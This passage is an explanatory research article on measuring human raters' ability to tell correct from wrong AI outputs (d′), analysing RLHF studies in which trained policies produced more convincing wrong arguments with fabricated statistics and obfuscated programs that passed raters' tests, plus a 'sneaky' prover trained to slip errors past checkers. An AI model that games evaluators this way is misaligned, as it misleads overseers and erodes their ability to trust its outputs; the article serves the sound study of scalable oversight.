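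No output has become more misleading, and raters now approve 16 wrong outputs instead of 22. But if H is 0.80 in both rounds, d′ falls from 1.61 to 1.09. If the old policy also produced 100 correct outputs, the 60 corrected ones bring that total to 160, and the share of approved outputs that are wrong falls from 22% to 11%. Anyone relying on the raters' approval is therefore better off, despite the lower d′.

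This is the spectrum effect from medicine again, with obvious errors in place of clearly ill patients. Researchers can detect it by sorting the errors by type and calculating F for each type. In this example, F would be 0.1 for obvious errors and 0.5 for subtle ones in both rounds. The sorting mustn't depend on which errors the raters caught, because the categories would then reflect the raters' performance.

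Preference training tends to select errors this way because an error that people don't notice doesn't lower an output's rating. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model to find mistakes and used it on ChatGPT training data. It identified hundreds of errors in answers that people had rated "flawless". Those ratings would not have penalized the policy for making such errors.

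The same work shows how filtering faults can change how hard the remaining ones are to find. McAleese and colleagues used two sets of faulty programs. In one, an earlier rater had already noticed each fault, and these were typically easier for people to spot. In the other, contractors inserted the faults and checked that an automated critic missed each one at least once in three attempts. This check made the faults noticeably subtler and harder for both the research team and the critics to find. Selecting for errors that a checker misses has a similar effect even if a policy, unlike the contractors, isn't trying to fool the checker.

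Training also changes accuracy more on some questions than on others. Shapira and colleagues show that, at the optimum, the change in how often a policy's outputs have some trait scales with p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the old policy's output for that prompt had the trait. If the trait is correctness, training can change accuracy a lot on questions the old policy got right half the time, but changes it little on those it almost always got wrong. The remaining wrong outputs will then come increasingly from questions the policy can't answer, and raters may find those questions hard too.

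But training doesn't always remove the easy errors first. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions that people consider moderately or very difficult, with no clear gain on easy ones. Wrong answers to hard questions can still be easy to spot, since people can check a hard anagram in seconds. Still, researchers who attribute a rise in F to the removal of obvious errors need to show that such errors became a smaller share of the wrong outputs.

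### Reward models can favour features that raters don't

The derivation assumed that the reward equals raters' average impression, but a reward model can learn biases that the raters it was trained to imitate don't have.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured how differently models and people judge five features of responses: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite responses to 100 questions to add more of the feature while changing little else. They then compared the preferences of reward models and AI evaluators with the majority vote of three people. The models' preferences conflicted with the people's in 39.4% of cases. Averaged across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's preferences and −0.12 with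 people's.

How often reward models and people disagreed depended on the feature. Both preferred responses with lists, and they disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half. Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of the problem to the reward models' training data. In training pairs where only one response contained jargon, people had chosen that response 54.4% of the time. The reward models seem to have learned a much stronger preference from this slight imbalance.

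Two smaller pieces of evidence also support this. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the AI judges preferred responses with headings and bullet points on pairs where human readers did not, though GPT-4o matched the human readers. The human comparison used only 30 pairs. *BiasReducer* (2026) built a test for reward models from real cases in which people preferred the shorter response even though the longer one had at least as much formatting.

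All these comparisons are about which response people prefer, and people can prefer a response for reasons other than correctness. The comparisons show that reward models and people differ, but not how much a feature changes perceived correctness.

The earlier formula can allow for a reward that differs from raters' impressions. If the reward r and the average perceived correctness a jointly follow a normal distribution among outputs of one kind, then that kind's mean perceived correctness changes by

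Cov(a, r)/β,

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if outputs with higher rewards also tend to seem more correct. When the reward equals perceived correctness, the covariance is s² and the earlier result returns. If a reward model favours a feature that has no effect on raters and no connection with anything that does, the feature will spread without changing d′. If the feature puts raters off, it can lower the perceived correctness of the outputs that contain it. Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result, which doesn't need normal distributions: a trait becomes more common exactly when it has a positive covariance with the exponential weight that training gives to each output.

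They applied this to sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. But the rater in a d′ study usually isn't the user, so a response that agrees with the user's mistake may earn a high reward without convincing the rater, unless the rater shares the mistake.

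Correcting a reward model can also have side effects. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with RLHF and added a penalty for long responses. The responses became shorter, but the model expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Without the penalty, training changed neither its confidence nor its accuracy. The increase in confidence therefore came from the penalty, which is evidence against the assumption that RLHF always makes a policy more assertive.

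### Correct outputs become harder to follow

d′ can also fall because raters stop recognising correct outputs. Return to the starting values of the example with equal spreads, and suppose that correct outputs become 0.6 less convincing while wrong ones stay the same. d′ falls from 1.5 to 0.9, as it did when wrong outputs became 0.6 more convincing. But now H falls from 0.77 to 0.56, and F stays at 0.23. c rises from 0 to +0.30, so the raters appear to have become stricter.

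This can't happen in the idealised case where the reward equals perceived correctness, because every mean then rises by s²/β. It can happen only if the reward differs from raters' impressions. A reward model that gives higher scores to jargon could have this effect if raters have trouble following the jargon. So could a reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct, since it doesn't reward clear explanations. Experimenters have measured a loss of legibility after this kind of training.

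Hosking and colleagues' experiment offers some indirect support. They also had models write in simple or complex language, and the researchers counted fewer factual errors in the complex outputs. Crowdworkers' error estimates hardly differed between the two styles, so they didn't notice the improvement. However, they rated the complex outputs somewhat higher for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.53. That seems to conflict with the idea that complexity makes people reject correct outputs, at least for the summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in this experiment. A long proof or program may be different, because raters have to follow each step to approve it confidently.

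H can fall even if the outputs that were already correct stay as clear as before. Suppose a policy solves 100 problems before training, and raters approve 85 of the solutions. After training, it also solves 60 harder problems, with long and intricate solutions. Raters still approve 85 of the original solutions, and they approve 33 of the new ones. H falls from 0.85 to 118/160, or 0.74, which lowers d′ by about 0.4 if F doesn't change.

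## Reading the experiments that compared outputs before and after training

A study can separate harder outputs from worse raters by having the same people judge both policies' outputs over the same period, without knowing which policy produced each output. If their judgments still differ between the two policies, the difference must come from the outputs. Wen and colleagues came close to this design. They don't report d′, but their figures allow a rough estimate.

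### How the main experiment worked

The experiment had three setups, each with its own reward. Two used questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test whose passages average about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words. Of the four answers to each question, the researchers kept only the correct one and the wrong one with the most votes. The policy, a small open model called Llama-2-7B, had to choose an answer and argue for it. In one setup, a task-specific reward model imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments. In the other, a general reward model imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' responses to the same prompt.

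The programming setup used problems from the APPS benchmark and Deepseek-Coder-7B as the policy. The researchers didn't have enough human judgments of programs to fit a reward model, so they used a simple rule to approximate raters' verdicts. In a pilot study, raters had written an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so training rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the problem's official set. This rule agreed with raters' verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as raters agreed with one another (0.63). The gold labels agreed with raters less well (0.49).

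For the questions, Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They tested each person on ten arguments and kept 35, dropping people with very low accuracy, particularly those who agreed with whatever the model argued. For the programs, they hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and kept 10. The others had submitted evaluations that looked chatbot-written or had been too careless with their tests. The remaining raters were probably more careful than a typical paid panel.

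In each comparison, raters judged both policies' outputs on 250 questions. Both policies were right on 100 of these, both were wrong on 100, and only one was right on the other 50. The researchers weighted the verdicts to represent the full range of questions, but calculated F using only the questions that both policies got wrong.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
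|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of outputs approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| F before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| F after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Share of all verdicts that were wrong, before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Share of all verdicts that were wrong, after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Raters who made more errors on the trained policy's outputs | 71% | 76% | 90% |

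Approval rose in every setup while the policies' correctness hardly changed. With the general reward, Wen and colleagues found that correctness fell by 1.8 points, so a developer who tracked only the approval rate would have wrongly concluded that the policy had improved.

The rises in F are hard to attribute to chance. Each setup had about 100 questions that both policies got wrong. If each output received one verdict, the rises would be 2.7 to 3.5 times their standard errors.

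### What the design rules out

The researchers assigned outputs to raters at random and didn't reveal which policy had produced them. If raters had become tired or careless during the study, they would have judged both policies' outputs less accurately, and the comparison would have stayed roughly fair. This protection depends on the two sets of outputs being mixed together throughout the study. A study that measures d′ before training and again months later doesn't have it, and needs something like an anchor set instead.

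A few unusually gullible raters could also have produced the result, so Wen and colleagues compared each rater's error rate on the two policies' outputs. Most raters made more errors on the trained policy's outputs (last row of the table). Paired t-tests gave p-values of 0.003 for both question-answering setups and 0.049 for programming. The programming result is fairly weak evidence by itself because only ten people took part.

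The programming data suggest that raters did not put less effort into the trained policy's outputs, as they might have done even without knowing the source, perhaps because those outputs looked more polished. Raters spent an average of 558 seconds on each of the trained policy's programs and 540 seconds on each of the untrained policy's, and their tests for the trained policy's programs were slightly more numerous and more varied. The question-answering data are weaker evidence. Raters used the full three minutes for both policies, but they could have spent that time skimming instead of checking. At 250 words a minute, they had time to read about a fifth of the passage.

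F can also rise when training corrects errors on easy questions but not on hard ones. Wen and colleagues avoided this by calculating F only on questions that both policies got wrong, which kept the questions the same before and after training. The overall error rate doesn't have this safeguard, since it also covers questions that only one policy got right.

Once these explanations are set aside, the most likely remaining reason for the rise in F is that the wrong outputs became more convincing. People from the same panel approved wrong outputs on the same questions more often when the outputs came from the trained policy.

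### Estimating d′ from the published figures

H is missing from the published figures, but the overall error rate contains it. If p is the share of outputs that are correct, then

error rate = p(1 − H) + (1 − p)F.

Solving for H requires a value for p. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique of the experiment by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, puts p at about 52% before training and 50% after it in the setup with the general reward. The task-specific setup started from the same policy, and training hardly changed its correctness, so 50% is a reasonable guess for both rounds. For programming, Chandna and colleagues measured 35% for the starting policy, and the estimates below use that figure for both rounds.

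| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated H before training | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Estimated H after training | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Estimated d′ before training | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Estimated d′ after training | −0.44 | 0.11 | 0.27 |

These estimates mix two sets of questions, because F comes from the questions both policies got wrong and the error rate comes from all of them. The change in approval offers a check that avoids the mixture. The approval rate is pH + (1 − p)F, and subtracting the error rate from it leaves p(2H − 1), which doesn't contain F. If p stays constant,

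change in H = (change in approval − change in error rate) / 2p.

By this method, H fell by about 10 points with the task-specific reward, rose by about 2 with the general reward, and stayed level for programs. The two methods' estimates of the change in H differ by up to 7 points. But using the second method throughout changes the table's values of d′ after training by less than 0.1, so the fall in d′ is a firmer result than the change in H.

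Raters had a low d′ even on outputs from before training, particularly on the questions. Wen and colleagues chose hard tasks and short time limits, so the experiment is weak evidence of how far d′ would fall among raters who start out doing well.

With the general reward, the criterion measure c also fell, from about −0.15 to somewhere between −0.4 and −0.6. But the same panel judged both policies' outputs without knowing which was which, so a general drift towards leniency would have affected both. The result looks like a real example of the earlier case A, where only the wrong outputs changed.

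Confidence ratings can normally help test whether the two bell curves are equally wide, but the payments in the programming task make these ratings hard to use. A correct verdict earned $9 at 100% confidence and $4 at 75%. A wrong one earned $1 at 100% and $2 at 75%, and an "unsure" answer earned $2. A rater with a 50% chance of being right could therefore expect $5 from claiming 100% confidence, $3 from claiming 75%, and $2 from answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against treating the ratings as true probabilities. They report that after training, raters approved more wrong arguments with 100% confidence, while the extra approvals of wrong programs came mainly at 75%.

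### A d′ below zero

After training with the task-specific reward, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. If half of the outputs were correct, raters must have approved a larger share of the wrong outputs than of the correct ones.

This conclusion holds even if p isn't exactly 50%, as long as between 41.5% and 58.5% of the outputs are correct. Raters who can't tell correct outputs from wrong ones make the most errors if they approve everything when most outputs are wrong, or reject everything when most are correct. Within that range, neither strategy leads to an error rate above 58.5%, so F must be higher than H, and d′ must be negative.

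Inconsistent rating alone can't make d′ negative. Rater noise appears only in the denominator of d′, so more noise brings d′ closer to zero but never past it. Leniency can't make d′ negative either, because d′ doesn't depend on the criterion. If tiredness or boredom only made raters' verdicts more erratic, it could explain a fall from 0.36 to 0, but not the further fall to −0.44.

d′ can fall below zero only if wrong outputs seem more correct, on average, than correct ones. Raters could contribute by overlooking errors while still giving credit for fluency or impressive statistics. But that would make d′ negative only if the wrong outputs had more of these features than the correct ones, so the outputs would still be part of the explanation.

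One possible reason the wrong arguments were more convincing is that each wrong answer was the most popular mistake on its question. Before training, raters might have rejected that answer because the argument for it was muddled. Once the arguments for correct and wrong answers were equally polished, raters who couldn't read the whole passage may have chosen whichever answer sounded more plausible, which would often have been the popular mistake.

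Chance could also explain the result. If only one policy answered correctly on half of all questions, the 50 sampled from that group would carry as much weight as the other 200. With one verdict per output, the standard error of the 58.5% figure would then be about 4 points, so the figure would be only a little more than two standard errors above 50%. The evidence that d′ fell is stronger than the evidence that it fell below zero.

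Curves of unequal width are a smaller worry. If one curve is much wider, F can exceed H even though correct outputs seem more correct on average, but only when the criterion lies above both means or below both. Here raters approved an estimated 48% of correct outputs and 65% of wrong ones, which would put the criterion between the means, with the wrong outputs having the higher mean, though 48% is too close to half to be certain of this.

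In the other two setups, d′ stayed above zero, so noise could in principle have caused the whole fall. The argument against that explanation depends on the random assignment, the blinding and the measures of effort.

### What made the trained policy's outputs harder to judge

The raters wrote down reasons for their verdicts, so Wen and colleagues could examine what had misled them. One question was what redirecting money towards open-access journals, which are free to read, could achieve. Both policies produced arguments that publishers' funds would increase. The untrained policy's argument was a loose chain of reasoning about publishers saving money, while the trained policy's consisted of what looked like quotations, with figures such as $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. A rater who approved the trained policy's argument cited the statistics as proof.

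Both policies often fabricated evidence, but the untrained policy's fabrications were sometimes nonsensical or unrelated to its answer. Its arguments also sometimes contradicted themselves, such as one that began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B. The trained policy's arguments were more consistent, and their causal errors were subtler. After training, wrong outputs therefore had more convincing features and fewer visible flaws.

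The untrained policy's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote, but the trained policy's wrong programs could pass all three to five of a rater's tests, so testing no longer reliably exposed errors. This may have happened because training favoured programs that passed the two easiest official tests, which resembled the tests raters wrote. Errors that such tests could catch became rarer, but training did not penalise errors that only harder tests could catch.

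In one example, the untrained policy's program kept its faulty logic in a separate, clearly named function, so raters could find the error easily. The trained policy's program for the same problem had no separate functions and used nested loops and conditions. It passed every test the raters wrote and convinced them, but it passed only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained policy's program.

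The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, but they also measured readability across the incorrect programs. After training, these programs had fewer helper functions and a higher complexity score, which counts the possible paths through a program. Raters who couldn't follow the code relied more on their own tests, and the reward had trained the model to write programs that pass that kind of check. So the outputs did change how raters worked, but calling this a decline in the raters would be misleading, because the same people could go back to reading the code when it was readable.

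To test whether the imperfect rewards were responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained policies on the gold labels, rewarding an output only if its answer was correct or its program passed every official test. Raters then judged outputs for 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, approval rose slightly or fell, and F rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. Reinforcement learning alone therefore didn't have the same effect on raters.

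For the questions, the gold labels rewarded correct answers but not good explanations, so the explanations were often unconvincing and raters tended to choose "unsure". The researchers counted "unsure" as a rejection, which lowers both F and H. A low F for the questions could therefore reflect more rejections of correct and incorrect outputs alike, with no improvement in d′. The programming control is more reassuring because raters there became more confident and their confidence matched their accuracy better.

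### The dispute over how the policies were trained

Chandna and colleagues examined the experiment's code and found problems with the training. The policy that answered questions received only the first few hundred tokens of each story, although Llama-2-7B could take in 4,096. They had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it classified about 86–88% as lacking enough information to identify the correct answer. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument but none of the story, so they couldn't check whether a quotation was genuine.

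In these conditions, a policy can do little to improve its answers but can still learn to write arguments that sound good. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code with the general reward, the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original experiment. Their trained policies each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting policy already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

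They then gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, which required Llama 3.1, a newer model that could handle longer texts. They also changed the instructions so that the policy reasoned before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original policy's accuracy had gone from about 52% to 50%.

In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but went back to the shortened stories and a reward model that saw no story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the decline in the original experiment depended partly on the older model or its instructions. They didn't test the model and the instructions separately. Each run with full stories took about three days on eight high-end processors, and their computing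 budget was small.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that the reward models' flaws were deliberate, because realistic human evaluation also involves shortened texts and limited information. They argued that a person with a few minutes can't check a long article either, and that popular training software often cuts texts short. The critics answer that the paper never mentions these choices, and that developers who found them in a real training system would treat them as serious bugs.

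The critics have the stronger case on whether the training was typical. The paper presents its results as the outcome of standard RLHF and doesn't make clear that the policy usually lacked the evidence it needed. The raters in the experiment had the passage, though hurried raters may overlook the relevant part. A reward model that never receives the passage can't reward a correct answer for being supported by it.

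The critique doesn't show that the raters changed. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the study, and they objected to the training, not to how the researchers assigned outputs to raters or hid where the outputs came from. If anything, the critique helps explain why the outputs became harder to judge, because training could improve almost nothing except their persuasiveness. It weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has an effect this large, but not the explanation that harder outputs lowered d′.

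No raters judged the repaired policy's outputs, so its effect on H, F and d′ is also unknown. A policy that is right 72% of the time can still produce wrong outputs that are harder to spot than the old ones, as the earlier example with unequal spreads showed.

The critics didn't retrain the programming policy or rerun the task-specific setup, which produced the negative d′, though its reward model had the same blind spot. They found that the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the programming problems before passing them to the policy, and limited programs to 384 tokens. They suggest that this limit encouraged dense programs, which may partly explain why raters found them hard to read.

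### Training that makes solutions easier or harder to check

If outputs affect how well people judge, some kinds of training should make raters more accurate. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, using school mathematics problems and models from the GPT-4 family. Their training used known answers instead of human preferences, so it isn't RLHF, but the study is useful here because the same group of people judged solutions from several stages and kinds of training.

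The main human study had 75 raters, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct and couldn't use a calculator or scratch paper. Kirchner and colleagues mixed solutions from the different policies at random and showed each rater a balance of correct and wrong ones from each policy. Nobody worked for more than four hours, which limited fatigue and learning, and raters didn't find out whether their judgments were right. After excluding four people who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgments.

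One of the policies was rewarded only for correct final answers. It became very good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, often solving the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Raters could reliably tell correct from wrong solutions written before this training, but they were noticeably slower and less accurate on solutions from 3,000 and 7,000 steps into it. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the policy couldn't solve reliably.

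The raters judged all the versions in random order, so a change in them over time can't explain the result. The result shows that d′ can probably fall without any reward for persuasion. This is only probable because the study measured accuracy, not d′, and accuracy can also drop if raters become much stricter or more lenient.

The choice of problems may also have contributed to the fall in d′. The researchers took up to one correct and one wrong solution per problem from each policy. In each round, they excluded about a third of the problems because the solutions were all correct or all wrong. A better policy makes mistakes mainly on harder problems, so if the exclusions differed between policies, raters may have judged the better policy's solutions on a harder set of problems.

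Kirchner and colleagues then tried to make solutions easier to check. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. A much larger model, the prover, wrote the solutions and played one of two roles. In both roles, they rewarded it for solutions that the verifier scored highly, but the solutions had to be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. They repeated this over several rounds, each time training the verifier on a mixture that included solutions from earlier provers.

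Raters judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly in later rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the starting policy's, and it solved far more problems than that policy did. It still solved fewer than the policy trained on correctness alone, a difference the researchers call a "legibility tax".

The raters' improvement on the helpful prover's solutions is good evidence that outputs can change raters' accuracy, because the raters again judged solutions from all the rounds in random order. The helpful prover's wrong solutions were accidental, as errors in ordinary use usually are. If anything, the researchers' choice of problems should have made an improvement less likely, since the later provers' mistakes would have come from harder problems.

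The evidence about the sneaky prover is weaker. Raters became less accurate on its solutions as training went on, which would fit the idea that its errors became subtler. But this result comes from an earlier pilot with only ten raters, who had a minute for each solution. They judged the rounds from earliest to latest over about a month, so the drop in accuracy could reflect changes in the raters as well as in the solutions. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed and suspect that learning or fatigue affected the data.

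The raters themselves may have changed during this pilot, which could bias its results in a way that random assignment prevented in the main study. Fatigue could have lowered their accuracy even if the errors were no harder to spot. Learning would have raised their accuracy and so hidden part of a real effect. We can't tell from the pilot's verdicts alone which of these happened.

A separate measurement suggests that the sneaky prover's solutions changed. Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 score the validity of small portions of each wrong solution. The lowest score within a solution stayed very low across rounds, so GPT-4 could still find a flaw. The average score rose, which means that the rest of the solution had become sounder. Early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes and steps that didn't follow, while the error in one later solution was giving November 11 days. Even a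 rater who is as alert as on the first day is more likely to miss a single slip like that in a minute than a series of obvious mistakes.

The same pilot included training closer to RLHF, in which the prover's reward was the verifier's score, whether or not the solution was correct. Raters' accuracy on this prover's solutions didn't rise significantly over three rounds. This hints that rewarding only what convinces a judge doesn't make outputs easier for people to check, but the evidence is weak because there were only ten raters and the rounds were in a fixed order.

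## Testing for rater change with a fixed set of old outputs

Raters sometimes get worse between measurements, so a researcher who attributes a fall in d′ to harder outputs also needs to check whether the raters got worse. The most direct check is to have raters judge some of the old outputs again. Since these outputs haven't changed, if raters do worse on them, the raters or their working conditions have changed.

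### How raters can change between measurements

A change in the panel's members matters if raters differ in skill, as the ultrasound examiners did. Training doesn't make raters interchangeable. Licht, Gao and colleagues (2022) report in *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* that translation evaluators still varied widely in how they applied a scoring scale after instruction and training.

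The same people can also tire or lose interest. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, over about ten weeks. Agreement between the students, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the three gave longer and longer runs of the same label, as people do when they stop thinking about each item. Tweet length hardly affected agreement, which suggests that the students caused the drop. But each batch contained different tweets and the study had no independent correct answers, so it can't show how much accuracy fell, if it fell at all.

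A large decline in accuracy within one short session seems rare. For *CIFAR-10H*, a dataset of human image labels, 2,571 crowd workers each labelled 200 small photographs. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) identifies only 18 workers whose accuracy dropped by more than ten percentage points from the first half to the second. Those images were easy, though, and an hour of checking arguments against a long passage is probably more tiring.

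Raters' standards can shift without any loss of skill. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled examples of a rhetorical device in research papers. One called 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, on a different day, with no trend within either batch. *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) found a cause of such shifts in judgments of skin lesions. People judged images in blocks of 80, and in some blocks they learned after each image whether they had been right. After a block with this feedback, they became more reluctant to call a lesion cancerous in the next block if 20% of the lesions had been cancerous, and readier to do so if 50% had been. Their d′ hardly changed. A shift in standards should therefore mostly affect the criterion, but it can lower a pooled d′ if some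 raters shift more than others.

Some raters use a chatbot to do their work. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, estimated that around 30% of crowd workers used one when summarising scientific abstracts. Asking workers not to use chatbots and making text harder to copy cut that share by about half. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers, and 44 had noticed answers generated by chatbots. Both figures are for writing tasks. A click on "approve" or "reject" gives researchers less evidence of chatbot use, although Wen and colleagues dropped some programming raters whose written evaluations looked like a chatbot's.

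Chatbot use could raise or lower d′, because a chatbot may catch errors that a hurried person misses but miss others. Even raters who only consult a chatbot are likely to move towards its view. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment with 410 people, annotators who saw a language model's suggested labels gave labels closer to the model's.

Finally, raters can learn to check less when outputs are good. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." In their experiment, the 36 participants often missed faults in an AI agent's code that caused no visible failure, and remained confident. *Authorship Drift* (2026) measured trust while people wrote with a language model, and found that it rose by 0.11 points per turn on a seven-point scale.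 People who trust a model more don't necessarily check its work less, but months of polished outputs could plausibly affect a panel in this way.

It is hard to tell from ordinary records whether raters have changed. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The reviewers' approval rate rose from 30.5% in the first half of their reviews to 36.6% in the second. Approval of human-written code showed no such trend over the same months, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient about everything. But the researchers couldn't rule out that the agents' code had improved. To tell whether the reviewers or the code had changed, they would have needed the reviewers to judge some of the early code again.

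### Judging old and new outputs in the same period

If a researcher still has outputs from before training, the cleanest design is to have one panel judge them together with outputs from after training.

1. Sample outputs at random from the old policy and the new one, taking correct and wrong outputs separately. Use the same questions for both policies where possible, and set the gold labels in the same way.
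2. For each question, decide at random which raters see the old policy's output and which see the new policy's. Nobody sees the same question twice.
3. Mix the two sets in a fresh random order for each rater. Don't reveal which policy wrote an output, or even that there are two.
4. Keep the instructions, pay and time limit the same throughout, and don't tell raters whether their verdicts were right.
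5. Calculate d′ for each policy, within each rater if there are enough verdicts, and compare.

Tiredness or a shift in standards then affects both sets of outputs, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment. For the same reason, *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* treats comparisons between groups of randomly ordered items as safer than overall rates.

A change in the raters over time can't create a difference between the policies in this design, but it can make an existing difference larger or smaller. Tired raters may still notice a program that crashes but miss one that fails on an unusual input. A researcher can check for this by comparing the difference between the policies in the first and last parts of each rater's work.

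Showing all the old outputs before all the new ones would lose most of the protection. Radiologists face the same problem when they compare two types of image, and the usual advice is to have half the readers start with each type. Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, reviewed 68 radiology experiments in which the order could have mattered and found that 15 used an order that could bias the result.

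### Adding an anchor set when the measurements are months apart

The mixed design compares two policies using today's raters, so it doesn't show why today's d′ is lower than the one a different panel produced last spring. To find that out, today's raters must also judge an anchor set, a fixed set of old outputs that last spring's panel already judged.

1. At the first measurement, choose the anchors at random from the outputs in the study, before looking at the raters' verdicts. Include both correct and wrong ones.
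2. Store everything a rater saw, including the question, any source passage, the formatting, the instructions and the time limit. Also store each person's verdict and not just the averages.
3. Have at least two of the early raters judge each anchor independently.
4. At the second measurement, mix the anchors with the new outputs in random order, without marking them.
5. Calculate three values of d′: early raters on the anchors, later raters on the anchors, and later raters on the new outputs.

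Researchers have to plan for this test from the start, because existing data rarely allow it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes that in the more widely used preference datasets, the same person has rarely rated the same output twice.

Suppose a study produces these results:

| | Old outputs (anchors) | New outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Early raters | 1.5 | not measured |
| Later raters | 1.4 | 0.9 |

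d′ fell from 1.5 to 0.9, a total of 0.6. On the same old outputs, later raters scored 0.1 lower than early ones, so 0.1 of the fall goes with the raters. The same later raters scored 0.5 lower on the new outputs than on the old ones, so 0.5 goes with the outputs:

1.5 − 0.9 = (1.5 − 1.4) + (1.4 − 0.9) = 0.1 + 0.5.

The arithmetic always works, but its interpretation depends on the empty cell, which is the early raters' d′ on the new outputs. The early raters never saw those outputs, which didn't exist yet. Saying that the change in raters lowered d′ by 0.1 on the new outputs assumes that the effect was the same as on the old ones, so that the early raters would have scored 1.0.

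Other values are possible. If the later raters are simply less consistent, and the output spread is the same in both sets, their d′ should be lower by the same proportion on both. The early raters would then have scored 0.9 × 1.5/1.4, or about 0.96, on the new outputs, which hardly changes the split. But if the later raters have stopped doing a check that matters little for the old outputs and a great deal for the new ones, the early raters might have scored 1.3 on the new outputs. The change in outputs would then have lowered the early raters' d′ by only 0.2, and the change in raters would account for the other 0.4.

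No later experiment can fill the empty cell, even by bringing back the early raters, because they may have changed too. At best, researchers can rely less on the assumption by including anchors that resemble the new outputs, such as old answers with subtle errors. If the later raters do as well as the early ones on those anchors too, it is hard to argue that a loss of skill explains the fall.

The split also doesn't identify the original cause of the fall in d′. If raters check less because they have seen months of polished outputs, the resulting loss counts toward the raters' share, even though the policy's outputs caused it.

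### Trend scoring in educational testing

Testing organisations have used anchor sets for years. When an exam reuses a question with written answers in a later year, a rise in the average score may mean that students improved or that scorers became more lenient. The organisation therefore has the later scorers re-mark a sample of the earlier students' original answers, which is called trend scoring. If the scoring has drifted badly, the organisation may have to treat the question as a different one in the later year, or drop it.

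The way an organisation picks the old answers can produce drift that isn't there. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, illustrate this with answers that scorers mark as 1 or 2. In their example, the second scoring is as unpredictable as a coin toss. Of the answers that first got a 1, half get a 1 the second time and half get a 2, and the same is true of the answers that first got a 2. Only the mix of old answers differs between the rows below. (The labels for the two occasions in the published table seem to be swapped, so this version follows its caption.)

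| Old answers chosen for rescoring | Average first score | Average second score | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 that got a 1, 50 that got a 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | none |
| 10 that got a 1, 90 that got a 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.4 stricter |
| 80 that got a 1, 20 that got a 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 more lenient |

The later scorers behave identically in all three rows, so at most one of the conclusions can be right. If scoring hasn't changed, the two selections that show a change create false drift, and if it has, the selection that shows no change hides real drift.

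Choosing many answers for their high first scores makes the second scores look strict, even if nobody's standards have changed. A score reflects luck as well as quality. An answer with a high first score is more likely than average to have had a generous scorer, and a second scorer probably won't be as generous.

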